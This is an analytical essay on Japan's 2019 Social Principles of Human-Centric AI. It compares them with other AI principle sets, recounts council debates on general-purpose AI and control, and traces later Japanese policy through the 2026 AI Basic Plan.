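So many bodies published AI principles in these years that researchers began to count them. By December 2019 the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights had found more than 260 policy initiatives on AI in European countries and the international organisations they belong to. Roger Clarke devised a 50-point scale that measures how many subjects a set of AI principles covers, but not whether anyone acts on it. Gascon Marcen cites his scores of 37 for the EU Guidelines and 20 for the OECD recommendation. She gives no score for the Social Principles, and the OECD score can't substitute for one, even though the two texts are close in origin.

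Harvard's Principled Artificial Intelligence project looked for common themes and, according to Gascon Marcen, found eight, including privacy, accountability, fairness and human control of technology. Three of the council's seven principles, those on education, fair competition and innovation, have no theme of their own on that list. MIC's table has a row for education but not for the other two. Anyone who relied on such lists would miss much of what is distinctively Japanese about the council's text, including its call for deregulation.

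Surveys can also make agreement look deeper than it is. The review that Hatakeyama and Oiso used concluded that the world's AI guidelines agree only superficially on which values matter. Brent Mittelstadt, whom Gascon Marcen also cites, warned in 2019 against celebrating a consensus on high-level principles that hides deep political disagreement.

### A tool or a partner?

Some readers attribute the differences to culture. They say the Japanese see AI as a partner and are optimistic about it, while Westerners see it as a tool and worry about the risks.

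The Social Principles offer little support for the idea of AI as a partner. The council wrote of "using AI as a tool" in its passage on dignity and called AI a technologically advanced tool under the human-centric principle. The closest it came to describing a partnership was a phrase in the innovation principle about people who "evolve together with AI development".

Other Japanese texts better support the idea that Japan sees AI as more than a thing. MIC's basic philosophy has people living in harmony with AI networks. The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, an academic body, went further in its 2017 ethical guidelines, where it wrote that if AI is to become a member of society, or something like one, it must be able to follow the same ethical rules as the organization's own members. Hatakeyama and Oiso also found passages in the MIC principles that describe AI as something that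 can act or receive trust, while most of the documents they used for comparison treat it as a mere thing. They considered this a Japanese contribution worth promoting abroad. But those other documents came largely from Europe and North America, and MIC says in a footnote to its guidelines on AI use that AI supports human activity and should not be treated like a human being. MIC also warns users against becoming so attached to a pet robot that they confide sensitive information to it.

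Kozuka looked for cultural features in MIC's 2017 draft and found "no trace" of them. He noted that the Japanese love of robots might be a myth, and that a government hoping to lead an international debate would gain nothing by stressing its own peculiarities. The same reasoning applies to the Social Principles, which Japan intended to present to the world.

The contrast between European precaution and Japanese optimism has more support, at least in the texts. The European group asked developers to take a preventative approach to risk, while the Japanese council presented AI mainly as a remedy for social problems. But law and economic circumstances can explain much of this difference. Some European countries have used strict liability, under which a company pays for damage even if it was not at fault, to win public acceptance for new technologies. Kozuka notes that Japan has rarely done so,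 with mining and nuclear power among the few exceptions. Hatakeyama and Oiso associate the fear of losing jobs to AI with high unemployment or tensions over immigration, and Japan was short of workers.

Not all Europeans were cautious. The chair of the EU expert group, who came from business, held a view similar to Kitano's in Japan. The chair was reluctant to regulate AI early for fear of limiting innovation, and preferred to adapt the law as problems arose.

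## Do they address the risks of advanced AI?

The Social Principles contain nothing specific to advanced AI, meaning systems with broad abilities near or above human level, which many researchers call artificial general intelligence (AGI). The first sentence of the Cabinet Office text mentions threats to "the survival of humankind", by which the council meant environmental damage, inequality and resource depletion. It presented AI as a way to deal with them.

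The security principle comes closest to addressing these risks. The council admitted a weakness involving rare events and deliberate attacks, but only within "the scope of currently available technologies", which suggests it thought progress might fix the problem. It did not consider that more capable systems might bring new dangers.

The Social Principles omit several subjects that now dominate the debate. The council wrote nothing about people losing control of an AI system, or about criminals and terrorists using AI to cause mass casualties. It asked policymakers and managers to appreciate that people could deliberately misuse AI, but did not say how bad the results could be. It wanted methods for testing AI and confirming its quality, but did not ask anyone to test a system before release. A developer who discovered that a new model could help an amateur make a pathogen would find a general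 call for risk management in the document, but no advice on whether to release the model.

The council warned twice against over-dependence on AI, but it had ordinary tools in mind. In June 2018 Shinichi Urakawa, the insurance executive on the council, said that speech recognition at his company's call centre had improved in four years from just over 70% accuracy to about 94%, better than new employees. He expected people to trust such a system more and more once it overtook them, and wanted a clear division of responsibility between people and AI. Trusting advanced AI in the same way would be dangerous, because people who no longer check a system will not notice when it goes wrong. The Social Principles mainly propose education as the remedy for over-dependence.

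None of the scholars discussed so far criticises the Social Principles for neglecting advanced AI. Ichikawa comes closest, but explains Japan's lack of concern about AGI rather than objecting to it. The criticism is therefore based on a reading of the document itself, and it would be unfair if nobody else was writing about these risks in 2019.

### Long-term risk in other principles of the time

Some people were already addressing the risks of advanced AI before Japan published its principles. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the 23 Asilomar AI Principles in February 2017. The comparison table by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications includes them but not the Beijing AI Principles, which also belong in the comparison.

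| Principles | Closest provisions on advanced AI |
|---|---|
| Asilomar (February 2017) | Goals that match human values, strict controls on AI that improves or copies itself, superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity |
| MIC draft for developers (July 2017) | Checks in advance, trials in a sandbox, supervision by people or by other trustworthy AI |
| Social Principles (March 2019) | People decide how to use AI, and society promotes research to assess and reduce risks |
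| EU Guidelines (April 2019) | Human oversight, and a short passage on longer-term concerns |
| OECD recommendation (May 2019) | Robust and safe systems and room for human decisions, but nothing on AGI |
| Beijing AI Principles (May 2019) | Continued research on the risks of AGI and superintelligence |

Japan's omission of the risks of advanced AI was common. The OECD governments also left the subject out, but the EU expert group kept a passage on longer-term concerns in both its December 2018 draft and its final Guidelines, even though its members disagreed about whether AGI was a realistic prospect.

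MIC's draft is the most awkward comparison for the council, because MIC, a Japanese ministry, had written a principle on controllability almost two years earlier, and developers did not have to believe in AGI to follow it. They can test a new system in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do no harm.

The council had also heard of these ideas at its first meeting, on 8 May 2018, when the secretariat included the Asilomar principles in its overview of foreign initiatives, according to the Cabinet Office minutes. The secretariat also summarised a report by an earlier Cabinet Office panel, which had raised the need to keep AI technology from becoming uncontrollable. Yasuo Kuniyoshi, a robotics researcher, gave one reason for caution about promising control when he pointed out that MIC's demands for explainable and controllable AI were far from simple and that existing technology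 could not meet them.

### A short debate in 2018

The minutes record a brief debate on AGI. It began with a paper from the AI company Preferred Networks, which distinguished three meanings of "AI": general-purpose AI like the robots in Japanese comics, networks of complex information systems, and statistical machine learning. The company's representative told the first meeting that a discussion of general-purpose AI could not be precise, because real AI might well take a different form.

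Kazuto Ataka of Yahoo Japan wanted the principles to focus on stopping people from misusing AI rather than on stopping AI from running out of control. He proposed a ban, in principle, on using AI in weapons on land, at sea, in the air and in cyberspace, but the adopted text contains no such ban.

Ryota Kanai, a former neuroscientist who runs the AI company Araya, took the long-term questions more seriously. He told the same meeting that he believed AI could one day become conscious. Discussions of the singularity, the idea that AI will far surpass human intelligence, tended to centre on whether people believed in it, so he suggested an academic field to study its likelihood and possible scenarios. But he thought the public mainly feared that an already powerful organisation would use AI to become unbeatable. The council addressed that fear in its fair competition principle. It did not adopt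 his proposal for a research field, although its general call for research on risk could cover one.

Hiroshi Nakagawa of RIKEN raised a control problem that did not depend on AGI. He noted that trading programs had repeatedly caused sudden market crashes by interacting in ways nobody fully understood, and suggested using other AI systems to watch for danger and issue warnings. MIC's draft included a similar idea, but the Social Principles do not.

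In the main exchange, on 1 June 2018, Hiroshi Maruyama of Preferred Networks compared general-purpose AI with Astro Boy and the Terminator and said it should have low priority, according to the Cabinet Office minutes. He thought machine learning reproduced statistical patterns and would not have flashes of insight. That limit looks much less certain today. He was far more worried that companies or governments would use data to steer people's behaviour.

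Law professor Takehiro Ohya agreed about the priority but objected to ignoring general-purpose AI. He argued that if the law did not cover it, there would be no rules when it appeared and ran out of control. Companies would also have a reason to describe ordinary products as general-purpose AI, and regulators would then have to prove them wrong. He wanted the council to keep general-purpose AI within the scope of its preparations, even if the provisions were thin.

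Ohya also argued more broadly that AI makes it harder to apply the usual rule in Japanese law, under which people are liable for an accident if they could have foreseen and prevented it. AI's decisions are hard to predict, and it can act faster than anyone can intervene. When messengers carried share orders on foot, he said, a trader who had made a mistake could run after them. For risks that nobody can foresee or control, he mentioned liability without fault, as for nuclear accidents. This discourages an activity but allows it for those prepared to pay for any damage.

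Ohya got the minimum he asked for. The council's broad definition of AI covers AGI, so a company could not escape the principles by claiming to have built AGI. But the council added no provision for the case he described. Hiroshi Yamakawa, the member who led a project to build AI with human-like abilities, is not on either meeting's attendance list.

### What Ohya and Hirano said later

Ohya returned to the subject in *法哲学の視点で AIを考える* (2024), an interview published by Keio University. He said that people expected AGI by 2040 or 2050 and that experts were discussing what law to prepare for it. He no longer considered general-purpose AI a dream, noting that ChatGPT, though it produced only text, could produce every kind, including computer code. But he did not expect Japan to pass a law regulating AI in the near future. Parliament passed the AI Promotion Act the following year, though without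 penalties for companies. Ohya also said that amending a Japanese law could easily take ten years, so legislators would have to start long before the AGI dates he cited.

Susumu Hirano, another council member, later joined the study group that prepared the Act. In *AI法案とAI制度研究会* (2025), slides for a talk that March, he picked out two risks: automated decisions about people and over-dependence on AI. On over-dependence, he quoted the human-centric principle from the 2019 text, which was written about such harms. His examples of automated decisions were American. Houston had dismissed teachers based on scores from a secret algorithm, and a Michigan system had wrongly accused people of unemployment benefit fraud in 93% of its decisions. The slides list controllability among the marks of trustworthy AI but do not discuss AGI.

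### Does Japan worry less about AGI?

In a June 2025 paper for CSIS, Ichikawa distinguishes "real social risks", such as accidents and rights violations, from anxiety that AI will develop into AGI and threaten humanity's survival. Ichikawa argues that the Japanese public shares little of this Western anxiety and is more optimistic about AI. The paper attributes the difference to religion and to popular culture's portrayal of people and machines, and calls the lack of anxiety the main reason for Japan's soft-law approach.

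The support for this claim is rather thin. Ichikawa relies on factors identified by Japanese AI governance researchers, which plausibly explain why attitudes might differ but don't show how much they do. Ichikawa also notes that Japan's 2022 AI strategy mentioned governance far less often than comparable foreign strategies did. This is evidence of the government's priorities, which the public may not have shared.

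The explanation also fits the Social Principles badly. MIC officials and advisers worked in the same culture and still wrote a controllability principle. Ichikawa suggests that attitudes in China may resemble Japan's, yet the Beijing principles mention AGI and superintelligence. On the council, Ohya worried about AI running out of control, and Kanai wanted to study the possibility. Members who set AGI aside gave professional reasons, mainly that nobody could discuss it precisely.

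Economic worry explains more than Ichikawa's theory does. At the first meeting Hiroaki Kitano, the vice-chair, compared Japan's position in AI to losing an away match 5–0, and said principles would be useless unless Japanese industry won. Yutaka Matsuo, who chaired the Japan Deep Learning Association, agreed that Japan had to win in industry first. Kitano explained that the business federation Keidanren was asking what safeguards Japan needed to deploy AI quickly. People who start from that question will naturally look for safeguards against failures in the products they hope to sell soon. Ichikawa's theory may still help to explain why nobody outside the council demanded more.

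Ichikawa may have seen some of this firsthand. The minutes list someone of the same name, then at the research institute AIST, standing in for a council member in June 2018 and February 2019.

### The revision that did not come

In its conclusion, the council requested future revisions, which Koichi Hori, an engineering professor, had argued for at the first meeting. He said that some of the government reports before the council were already slightly out of date and that the council needed a permanent arrangement for dealing with surprises.

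The council continued to meet after 2019, including in December 2020. It also met on 21 December 2022, weeks after the release of ChatGPT, and this time Yamakawa attended, according to the Cabinet Office's *令和4年度 第2回 人間中心の AI社会原則会議 議事要旨* (2022). But there is no sign that it revised the text. The timeline by 飯野, which runs to 2024, lists only the March 2019 version. The government also cited that version when it issued its guideline on the proper development and use of AI in December 2025, according to One Asia Lawyers Group's *日本の AI 法制* (2026). That guideline lists ten elements of responsible AI, including safety as a separate element, so the government updated the ideas in a new document instead of revising the old one.

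### Later policy on advanced models

Japan did more about advanced AI through diplomacy. In May 2023, as chair of the G7, it launched the Hiroshima AI Process, and by December ministers had endorsed a framework that includes a code of conduct for developers of the most advanced systems. Under the code, as described in CSIS's *Shaping Global AI Governance*, developers should test systems throughout their life cycle, including by red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail or cause harm. They should also watch for misuse after release, protect their systems against theft and attack, and report publicly on what the systems can and cannot do. The code also names chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and models that copy themselves or train other models.

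The code therefore covers much of what the council left out, but it is voluntary. Since February 2025 developers have been able, but not required, to publish reports on how they follow it, which lets outsiders compare companies' promises. Nineteen organisations, seven of them Japanese, did so in the first round that April, and 24 had responded by December, according to One Asia Lawyers.

The government also announced an AI Safety Institute in December 2023, the month after Britain and the United States announced theirs. Ichikawa sees the quick decision as a sign of Japan's interest in international standards. The institute lets the state develop expertise in testing, which the council had not asked for, but it is not a regulator and cannot stop the release of an AI system.

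The ruling party's outline bill of February 2024 would have gone furthest. It would have required notifications and reports from developers of advanced foundation models (large models adaptable to many uses) that have a significant impact on society. Ichikawa doubts that the main motive was to reduce risks within Japan. The party wanted to avoid criticism for inadequate laws if advanced AI caused trouble somewhere in the world. The requirements would still have given officials information about powerful models before an accident, but the AI Promotion Act does not include them.

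The cabinet adopted its second AI Basic Plan on 14 July 2026. According to a summary by One Asia Lawyers, the plan responds to rapid progress in AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, mainly by urging organisations to rebuild their work and decision-making around AI. On risk, the government promises faster investigations under the Act and continuous review of the rules, including the Act itself. The summary mentions no duty to test advanced models before release and no measures against loss of control. In 2025, parliamentary committees had asked the government to consider binding rules, graded by risk, if existing law proved inadequate for new dangers. The government intends to update the plan every year for the time being, so it will have regular opportunities to propose such rules.
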